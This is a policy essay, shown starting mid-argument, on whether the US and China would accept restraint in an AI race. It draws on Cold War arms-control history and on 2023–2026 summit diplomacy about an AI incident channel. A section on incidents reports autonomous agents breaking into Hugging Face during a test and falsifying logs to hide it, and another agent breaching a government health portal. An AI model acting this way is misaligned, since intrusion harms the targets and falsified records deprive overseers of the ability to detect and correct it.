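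The two governments may also disagree with each other about the risk. Suppose Washington puts it at 20 percent and Beijing puts it at 5. Beijing will race whatever Washington does. If Washington knows this, it will do better by racing too, with a payoff of −20 rather than the −28 it would get from restraint, even though it thinks the risk is higher than Beijing does. Both governments could also put the risk at 20 percent and still race because each thinks the other is unconcerned. Chinese leaders who worry about AI in private but sound confident in public may therefore make American restraint less likely.

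A president who leaves office in January 2029 may give less weight to a catastrophe that would come later. If he counts it as half as bad, the threshold in the illustration rises from 9.1 percent to 10/60, or 16.7 percent. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that patience favours pacing when the risk grows over the course of a race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later on.

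Finally, the politicians and companies within a state have their own interests. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American politicians are also trying to win elections, which can lead them to make decisions that hurt the country in the long run. A company cannot lose more than its own value, so suppose it assigns a global catastrophe a payoff of only −10. It would then prefer racing alone to joint restraint until the risk reached 50 percent, while its government would want to stop at 9.1 percent. This calculation leaves out executives' fears for themselves and their families, which may be one reason some have asked for a slower pace.

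### When a government would accept the argument

Five conditions follow from the models and their weaknesses. The figures again come from the worked illustration.

1. Officials believe in the risk. They must think that racing adds enough danger to outweigh what they hope to win, and that restraint would avoid it. The required risk is 9.1 percent if winning is worth 10, and 33 percent if it is worth 50.

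2. They trust the source of the warning. Suppose an official thinks the risk is 5 percent and hears an estimate of 30 percent. If she moves a sixth of the way toward it, she passes the 9.1 percent threshold, but she must move three-fifths of the way to reach 20 percent. She will probably move less if the warning comes from a rival government or from a company that would benefit from a slowdown. Her own scientists and intelligence agencies may persuade her more easily.

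3. They expect the rival to do the same. At a risk of 20 percent, they need to see at least a 40 percent chance of this. Verification can provide some of that confidence, and so can evidence that the rival's leaders fear the same catastrophe. This condition drops out only if a second racer would add a great deal of risk.

4. They could bear to come second. If defeat looks as bad as catastrophe, the trust they need rises from 40 to about 79 percent. Stafford and Trager, in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a bargain that could make second place more acceptable. The laggard gives up one dangerous line of research, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Neither side needs an outside enforcer if both gain more by keeping the bargain than by breaking it. But when the rewards for being first are high, the bargain works only for some sizes of gap between the rivals.

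5. They can bind the people who build AI. A president who accepts every other part of the argument still has to make OpenAI, Meta and xAI comply, and to convince Beijing that his successor will too. Xi has more direct power over Chinese companies, but he would have to convince Washington that he was not continuing the work in secret.

Some of the conditions are stricter than others. A greater risk can make up for weaker trust, and strong assurances can make up for a deep fear of losing. So a government that believes its system must prevail could still accept restraint, as long as it mainly fears defeat and will believe evidence about what its rival is doing. A government that refuses to revise its estimate of the danger is harder to persuade, and better inspections would not help if that estimate is below the threshold.

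## Past arms cases in which states accepted or refused restraint

Governments faced versions of the choice in these models during the Cold War, mostly over nuclear weapons. Some of the archives have since opened, so historians can compare what leaders said in public with what they told each other in private. No one outside the Chinese government can yet make that comparison for its AI policy.

### The Baruch Plan

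The first argument for restraint came from scientists in the leading country. Vannevar Bush and James Conant oversaw America's wartime research. In September 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, they estimated that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, they thought only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could protect the United States from the bigger bombs that would follow.

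Their thinking shaped the plan that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. An international authority would control atomic energy, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the bomb first, discuss how to check compliance afterwards, and keep the veto.

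Both plans would have left one side exposed because of the order of their steps. The Baruch Plan would have let the United States keep its bombs while inspectors examined Soviet industry. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could tell whether the Soviet Union was building bombs in secret.

The Soviet Union was building atomic bombs under a crash programme that Stalin had started in August 1945. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his government that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. Holloway (2020), in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, draws on Stalin's own files to describe these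 exchanges. He concludes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. Skobel'tsyn may have improved the Soviet proposal, but he did not change the policy behind it.

In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his.

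Stalin distrusted capitalist governments, but Gromyko's explanation would apply to almost any state whose rival alone had the bomb. Britain, a democracy and a close American ally, secretly decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### The missile gap

A country can also overestimate the rival it is racing. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about the country's long-range missiles. Many American politicians feared a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The gap was actually in America's favour. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had no more than about 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States.

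Moscow's boasting backfired. *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967), apparently prepared for NATO's governing council, says the supposed gap mainly caused an American build-up, which left the Soviet Union worse off than before.

The United States continued that build-up despite better information, and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The administration had learned early on how few missiles the Soviets had, but it did not know how many they would build next, and the air force was asking for more. A self-interested government may plan for the worst in this way, much as some supporters of an AI race base their case on what Beijing might do later.

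### Missile defence, refused in 1967

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both working on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists argued that ABMs would make both sides less safe. If one side built a defense, the other would add missiles until it could overwhelm that defense. In a crisis, each side would also have a reason to strike first, because its defenses could stop a weakened retaliation more easily than a full attack.

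McNamara illustrated the first point with casualty estimates. If the United States spent $10 billion on ABMs and the Soviets did not respond, a war that the Americans started would kill 70 million Soviet citizens and only 15 million Americans. Moscow could not accept this, so it would build until it could again kill about 80 million Americans. Washington would respond in turn, and he expected two decades of escalation.

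Moscow already knew that nuclear war was dangerous, but it still had to be persuaded that anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which it regarded as protection, would not protect it for long. In February 1967 the British made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in London. He was appalled, according to notes on the British record in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). He called the American position "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with killing people as cheaply as possible.

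But Kosygin also said he understood that defences encourage the other side to build more offensive weapons, and he admitted ABMs were very costly. His practical objection was that the money saved would go into offensive missiles. He pointed out that the United States was doing less work on defences than the Soviet Union. The Americans, who had more long-range missiles at the time, were asking him to stop building defences, where the Soviet Union was ahead, and saying little about limiting offensive missiles.

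President Johnson tried again in June, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch, McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons, but Kosygin answered as if McNamara had mentioned only defences. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, the official summary by Read, records that Johnson corrected him that afternoon. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows Kosygin making the same objection two days later. He also said there was little point in discussing military budgets while the Vietnam War continued. A study held by the Reagan Library covers these discussions under the heading "Talking Past One Another".

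Johnson told Kosygin that he had held off authorising a full ABM system to leave time for talks. Waiting was a modest sacrifice that signalled his interest in talks, but in September, with none arranged, his administration announced a limited system.

Kosygin's outrage was probably sincere, but his government had not made up its mind about McNamara's argument. A letter sent from Moscow to the American secretary of state that August, published by the National Security Archive (1967), describes a private conversation with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin said that McNamara should not have made his case before a large audience, and that he had found him much more convincing in a private talk. He also indicated that officials in Moscow had debated the question at length, and that opponents of an agreement could raise technical points that a diplomat could not answer.

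### Why both sides accepted in 1972

Moscow delayed arms talks by linking them to Vietnam and the Middle East. According to the State Department, the two governments were about to announce talks in August 1968 when Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The talks began in November 1969. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 banned missile defences covering a whole country and limited each side to two defended sites, which a 1974 protocol cut to one.

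In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista gives scientists much of the credit for the Soviet change of mind about ABMs. At the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, American scientists met Soviet colleagues who had access to the leadership. In his account, the Americans convinced these colleagues that ABMs were destabilising, and the colleagues then convinced the Soviet leaders.

Rani tested this account step by step on the Effective Altruism Forum. The evidence is best for the first step. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but grew more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. The evidence is thinner for the second step. Soviet scientists had access to the leaders, but few records survive of what they told them. Soviet negotiators did use the American argument, though they may have done so to make bargaining easier.

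Hearing the argument was clearly not enough to persuade Soviet officials. According to the 1967 NATO briefing, they had understood it well enough to publish rebuttals. Unlike McNamara, the scientists had time to meet the same people repeatedly over several years, and they could discuss what was good for the Soviet Union without seeming to bargain for Washington.

Cost and poor technology may explain the Soviet decision even if the scientists' argument did not change the leaders' minds. In August 1970 CIA analysts noted that Moscow had scaled back its own defences, probably because a determined attack could saturate or exhaust them. Burr (2001) includes their analysis in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. Leaders who thought ABMs would not work could achieve an arms-control success by giving them up and lose very little. Rani thinks it about equally likely that they reasoned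 this way and would have signed anyway, or that they still had hopes for the technology and needed the scientists' argument to persuade them. *Organizational Politics and Change in Soviet Military Policy* (Kaufman, 2011) offers a third explanation, based on how the organisations behind Soviet military policy behaved.

Even if the cost explanation is right, someone had to tell the leaders that the system could not stop a serious attack, and technical experts probably did so. Scientists may have had more influence by saying that the weapon was useless than by warning that it was dangerous.

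The balance of forces had also changed. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American notes from about May 1972, says that the Soviets were in full production of both ABMs and offensive weapons, while the United States could not compete in missile numbers until 1978. The Americans were ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. An interim agreement signed with the treaty also limited offensive missiles, so Kosygin's 1967 objection that the Americans wanted to limit only defences no longer applied. Parity, cost and persuasion all increasingly favoured a treaty between 1967 and 1972, so this case alone cannot show how much each contributed, though parity is the easiest to document.

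The American leaders had not been persuaded either. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told President Nixon that an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest", because it would help the Soviets retaliate after an American first strike. He and Nixon wanted a limited system, partly as a bargaining chip. But Congress disliked the cost and doubted the technology, and the programme survived a Senate vote in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie.

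In April 1970 the White House offered to let each side keep missile defenses only around its capital. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped them get money for more ABM sites. The Soviets were interested, and American officials began to worry that Congress would find out. If Burr is right, the White House helped produce the ABM treaty by making an offer it did not really want accepted. Neither government had to trust the other's motives, because each had its own reasons to doubt that it could win an ABM race.

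The theory behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty may have been partly wrong. *From the Archive* (2021) calls the simple action-reaction argument against ABMs incorrect, and Soviet warhead numbers kept rising quickly after 1972. Rani thinks the treaty did more good by making later agreements easier than by restraining the arms race directly.

### How well the two sides kept it

The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building an early-warning radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that faced inward over Soviet territory. In an internal note of December 1986, Katayev (1986) acknowledged the breach and added that the Americans disputed the official claim that the station tracked objects in space. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze publicly admitted the violation in October 1989 and compared the station's size to the Egyptian pyramids, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets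 Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The United States could spot something that large, and one radar did not give the Soviets a national missile defence, so Washington had time to protest without abandoning the treaty.

The United States also stretched the terms of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. After President Reagan announced his "Star Wars" missile-defence programme in 1983, his lawyers argued that a clause on future technologies allowed testing in space. According to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Disarmament in History and at Present*, the Soviets themselves had insisted on that clause to protect a secret laser project, which later failed.

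Soviet scientists advised their government to develop cheaper countermeasures to Star Wars rather than copy it, Physics Today reports. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) finds that the international network of disarmament advocates had considerable success in the Soviet Union in the 1980s, but less after 1989, when its members were freer to speak. In a closed system, an adviser who reaches the right few people may change policy quickly, and this could also be true of the Chinese scientists with access to Beijing's leaders. But the Soviet success was incomplete, as RIAC describes a large plan from 1985 that included combat stations in orbit.

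The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after thirty years. By then the Soviet Union was gone, and Washington was more worried about smaller countries with missiles. The United States was now the stronger party and decided it no longer needed the treaty.

### China as the latecomer

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in July 1963 to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. All three could keep testing underground and already had large arsenals or plenty of test data. China had not yet tested a bomb, and a first test is easiest above ground.

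Beijing had warned Moscow not to sign away China's right to make nuclear weapons, according to documents held by the Wilson Center. On 12 August 1963, Vice Premier Chen Yi told Pakistan's ambassador that the treaty was "targeted against us" and would create an American and Soviet monopoly. He also feared that Washington might give nuclear weapons to India. He made much the same case in private as his government made in public, though he was also trying to influence Pakistan (*Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi*, Wilson Center, 1963).

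China proposed instead that all countries destroy their nuclear weapons, close foreign military bases and stop every kind of nuclear test, including underground ones, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. Like the Soviet Union when Gromyko made his proposal in 1946, China had no nuclear weapons to destroy, so its own proposal required little of it.

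The Soviet government tried to appeal to China's self-interest by saying that two or three bombs would not solve its problem and would exhaust its economy, according to NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*. Beijing had little reason to take this advice from a country that had built thousands of bombs and had stopped helping China build its own.

China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. That day the Chinese government (1964) called the test ban "a big fraud" meant to preserve a monopoly, and said that the American threat had forced it to act. It also promised never to use nuclear weapons first and asked other countries to do the same. In 1966 an American ambassador asked whether China would consider a mutual no-first-use promise in connection with the test ban. The People's Daily dismissed this as another fraud, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Limited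 Test Ban*. China had proposed a similar promise itself, and apparently rejected this one because it was tied to the test ban.

Thirty years later China accepted a stricter ban. It had publicly supported a comprehensive treaty since October 1993 but kept testing, including on 8 June 1996, as the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996) records. On 30 July 1996 it announced that it would stop testing. The government said it was responding to non-nuclear countries and now had an effective force, according to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*. China signed the comprehensive ban that September.

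When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it had carried out about 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, and had far fewer warheads. It accepted a freeze on testing while well behind because it had enough weapons to deter an attack. Diplomatic pressure probably helped too, since the other nuclear powers had already stopped testing. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, so it is not in force. American officials have raised suspicions about activity at China's test site, but China has not announced a test since 1996.

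A state that is behind will therefore probably see a request to freeze as a request to stay behind. China raised that objection with a fellow Communist government as well as with Washington. It might accept a freeze once it has enough, even if it never catches up. "Enough" has a fairly clear meaning for nuclear weapons, because a country that can destroy a few of its enemy's cities after being attacked is hard to threaten. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar threshold. China may already be close to it if being a few months behind makes little difference, but there may be no safe level at which to stop if the leader's advantage keeps growing.

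### An agreement nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons, but it provided for no inspectors. Nixon had renounced these weapons in 1969. His officials thought the weapons added little to the nuclear arsenal, and feared that cheap germ weapons would mostly help weaker countries.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

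Soviet scientists had encouraged the biological weapons programme. Historians credit Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, with persuading the leadership to apply new genetic techniques to weapons, which also brought money to his field. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. They assumed that the Americans were hiding their programme better, and without inspections they could not tell whether it had ended.

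The United States still lost little by keeping its side of the treaty, because it had decided to stop before the treaty existed and relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country can accept a promise it cannot check if it would have chosen restraint anyway, but few people in Washington think the United States should restrain advanced AI without a promise from other countries.

### Which conditions recur

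| Case | Position of the state asked to hold back | Could others check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, Soviet Union, 1946 | No bomb | Only with intrusive inspection | Refused |
| Partial test ban, China, 1963 | No bomb | Yes, for tests above ground | Refused |
| ABM limits, Soviet Union, 1967 | Ahead in defences, behind in missiles | Largely | Put off |
| ABM Treaty, both, 1972 | Rough parity | Largely, by satellite | Signed; one clear Soviet breach; United States left in 2002 |
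| Biological weapons, Soviet Union, 1972 | Able to compete | No | Signed and secretly broken |
| Comprehensive test ban, China, 1996 | Far behind, but with enough | Largely, by seismic monitoring | Signed; no announced test since |

States refused agreements that would have denied them a weapon their rival already had. They signed once they had parity or a sufficient force, and usually when what they gave up was expensive or of doubtful use. Verification helped them keep the agreements but did not reverse the refusals. China rejected the 1963 test ban even though it could have verified compliance fairly well. Refusing states often objected to the terms even if everyone kept them, whereas the theoretical conditions put much weight on trust in the rival.

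Ideological hostility did not prevent agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1963 and 1972 treaties while each thought the other's system was illegitimate, and they negotiated the second while the United States was fighting a Soviet ally in Vietnam. Shared ideology also failed to bring China and the Soviet Union together. Hostility did make agreements slower and narrower. Kosygin tied arms talks to Vietnam, and Soviet officials assumed the worst about American biological research. Leaders who see every offer as a trick need better terms or more patient messengers to persuade them.

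These are only a few cases, and people remember them because of how they turned out. A commenter on Rani's study warned that we can learn little about ordinary dialogues between scientists from Pugwash, which was chosen for its success. Rani replied that the aim was to learn how much such meetings can achieve at their best. Many private warnings about weapons presumably changed nothing and left few records.

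The weapons also differ from AI. A satellite can photograph a missile silo or a large radar, but it cannot show whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. ABMs had no civilian use, so giving them up did not slow economic growth. Nuclear energy and biology were closer to AI because they had civilian uses. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that many early proposals for controlling nuclear energy began with the fact that it could provide both weapons and peaceful benefits. The plan to control all nuclear energy failed in 1946, and the Soviet Union hid its germ weapons behind civilian laboratories.

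## What the two governments have agreed on AI since 2023

Since 2023, the United States and China have agreed that AI could be dangerous and promised to warn each other about accidents, but they have not agreed to slow its development. The United States and the Soviet Union were at a similar stage in 1963, when they set up a hotline nine years before they limited any of their missiles.

The two governments' firmest agreements on AI are in joint texts, which commit both of them. More often, each government publishes its own summary of a meeting, called a readout, and can leave out whatever it dislikes. Sometimes the only evidence is an official's later account of an agreement that neither government has put in writing, which is weaker still.

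### From Bletchley to Lima

The first joint text was the Bletchley Declaration, which China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed at a summit in England in November 2023. They accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They promised to work together on the risks but set no limits on what anyone could build.

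Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and published separate accounts. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides never held a second round under Biden.

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their readouts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. Neither gave up much, since neither had said it wanted a machine to make that decision. The statement also left both free to use AI for earlier steps, such as detecting an attack or recommending targets.

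### The Beijing and Washington summits of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), he and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more cautious, describing the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for consultation.

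By July the two governments were planning a dialogue on AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda when Xi came to Washington. Chinese state media and commentators said Trump wanted the talks because he feared China was gaining the upper hand. Many also expected more American controls. Jonathan Czin described a similar suspicion of American offers.

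The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, covered it in one sentence after three paragraphs on trade. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry confirmed the dialogue four days later. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other about AI incidents affecting national security. Because trade officials led the talks, AI safety was discussed alongside tariffs from the start.

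On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Hours later, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The two statements are compatible, because a government can want people to control AI without wanting new international limits on it, but only Trump said that China shared his position.

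The governments published separate lists of results on 25 and 26 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two sides agreed to set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November, and create a communication channel for AI incidents.

The American list includes the same dialogue and channel but uses Trump's term, "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use this term. Xinhua's list uses "AI" throughout and records no such agreement. The name matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution whenever only one government reports an agreement.

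The same weekend, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He was also reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would go further than discussing risks in general, because each side would learn something about how the other decides that a model is safe.

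Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times. The readout includes no remark by Trump on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. He did not define guardrails, which could mean anything from a company's internal checks to a limit on training. He also told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation.

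The two presidents agreed to one joint text that day, a declaration with Vladimir Putin of Russia. Its four points, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), cover United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the legal immunity of officials, and nuclear risks, but not AI.

Bessent made the most specific claim about AI a day later, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on military uses. He described the agreement in several ways in the same interview, as quoted by AsiaOne. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

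The first of these versions would apply to a drone choosing a target, while the last would rule out little that either military is likely to do, since generals rarely let software start a major operation. If the last version is right, the agreement extends the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to other large operations.

According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xi's general remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. Even a written promise would need to define involvement, because an officer who approves whatever the system suggests is involved but hardly in control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's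 recommendations.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed it as upcoming two days before the leaders met. Officials may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session or published anything about testing methods by early December.

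Trump and Xi plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026. They still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and the future of their tariff truce. They do not seem to have announced any AI plans for the meeting.

The table shows where each point of agreement appears.

| Point | Joint text | American account | Chinese account |
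|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm (2023) | Yes, with 26 other countries and the EU | Same text | Same text |
| People control nuclear use (2024) | No | Readout | Readout |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | No | Fact sheet | Published list |
| AI should be called "super intelligence" (September 2026) | No | Fact sheet | Absent |
| Guardrails are good (November 2026) | No | Trump's remarks | Only Xi's call for human control |
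| People take part in military decisions (November 2026) | No | Bessent's interview | Absent |
| Slower development | No | Absent | Absent |

### Why runaway agents made a channel useful

The Bletchley signatories worried about accidents that had not yet happened. In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test and falsified logs to hide their actions, according to a Reuters account relayed by VOA. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

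If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, investigators in Beijing would have found an intrusion from American servers and an attempt to cover it up, and could reasonably have blamed American intelligence. A quick message from Washington explaining that a company's test had gone wrong might have prevented retaliation. Washington would want the same message if a Chinese company's agents entered an American power grid. So each government gains from the channel even if it deeply distrusts the other, and neither has to give up any capability.

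The breach probably did not cause the talks, because planning was already under way. Reuters reported the plans on 21 July, a day after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. But the incident gave officials a concrete problem to work on, and Bessent focused on the channel in the meetings before the September summit. The companies pressed for something similar at the UN Security Council on 23 September, where Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a global alert system and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting.

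A warning helps only if the other side believes it. A government caught in a deliberate intrusion could falsely blame a runaway agent, so the side receiving the warning would want technical evidence, such as records of the agent's instructions. Those records might reveal how the agent's developer trains its models or where its security is weak. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful in tense periods but would last only if the two sides found a way to protect sensitive information.

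### What the channel still lacks

The governments have not said which incidents they would report. Triolo thinks they would probably report an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face breach would count under Triolo's standard but perhaps not under Chan's.

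Even under Triolo's standard, Washington might not have told Beijing about either incident. In one, an American company's agents attacked another American company, Hugging Face, which is based in New York. The other involved an Australian portal. A channel only for incidents between the United States and China would have covered neither, although both were warnings about what such agents could do next.

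Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. Governments have some reason to report accidents. A state is unlikely to announce an attack it ordered, but it might warn the other side about criminals or terrorists using AI. Sisson also thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both presidents, so officials need a rule for when to alert them.

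Nobody has said publicly who will staff the channel or what must happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes. Triolo suggests using dedicated technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The choice matters because the trade negotiators who set up the channel probably could not tell from server logs whether an agent was still active.

Officials also can't pass on what they don't know. OpenAI says it discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out an attack that ended on 13 July. Triolo says both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. China's 2025 cybersecurity rule already requires some of this reporting. The American executive order of June and the September accord are voluntary, so neither requires a company to report an incident.

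In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need "a habit of talking" before a crisis comes. The two militaries have begun to form one. Their officials met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air.

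Even so, the two countries were making slow progress on the military memorandum on crisis communication that they promised in September. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes this to differing views within the American administration. Officials have discussed how to avoid accidents between ships and aircraft for decades. If they struggle to agree even on that, rules for AI incidents could take a long time.

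### China's multilateral diplomacy

While talking to the United States, China has been building support in other countries. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In 2024 China backed an American UN resolution on safe AI, and a few months later the United States supported a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive AI that the United States refused to sign.

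Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and China launched it there a year later. Roytburg reports that it began with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Times counted 28 partner nations, which would match if Roytburg's figure includes China. Beijing presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies.

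Sharing AI more widely would not slow its development, and may conflict with some safety measures. Pakistan, a founding member of the organisation, told the Security Council in September that measures "pursued in the name of safety" must not deny countries technology. Roytburg takes this as a criticism of American chip controls and of rules that would favour a few leading companies. Many of the organisation's members cannot build frontier models, so they have good reason to worry more about access to AI than about how fast those models advance.

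Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that when his staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them. They used an open model from China instead. His account supports China's case for openness because it suggests that defenders need open models, although attackers can use the same ones.

The organisation could eventually adopt common safety tests, and many countries might follow them. But the US government and the leading American AI companies would remain outside it. For now, Beijing gains friends and customers from it, and a chance to look more responsible than Washington.

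### Risk, influence and chips

Xi's concern about AI may be sincere. In both Washington and Shenzhen he called for human control of AI, and the Party has its own reasons to want it. But the phrase "human control" is also useful in diplomacy. Roytburg points out that Xi's wording in September closely followed what speakers had told the Security Council a day earlier. Xi could expect wide approval for the phrase, and it committed China to nothing specific.

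China also wanted better access to American technology, and looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September. At the White House, he said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. An official in Washington could easily take this as a request for chips.

In November, Beijing did not openly make AI safety talks depend on chips, as it might have if it cared only about chips. Kosygin had tied arms talks to Vietnam in this way. Washington announced new limits on rented computing power three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety. But refusing to cooperate would have been risky too. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes his warmth toward Trump as perhaps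 Beijing's best way to stop further controls. Xi could therefore have acted the same way whether he was worried about AI or only about chips.

American motives are mixed as well. Bessent wants to guard against shared risks, but he also told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An incident channel lets him pursue both aims because it does not reduce that lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. He said September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow.

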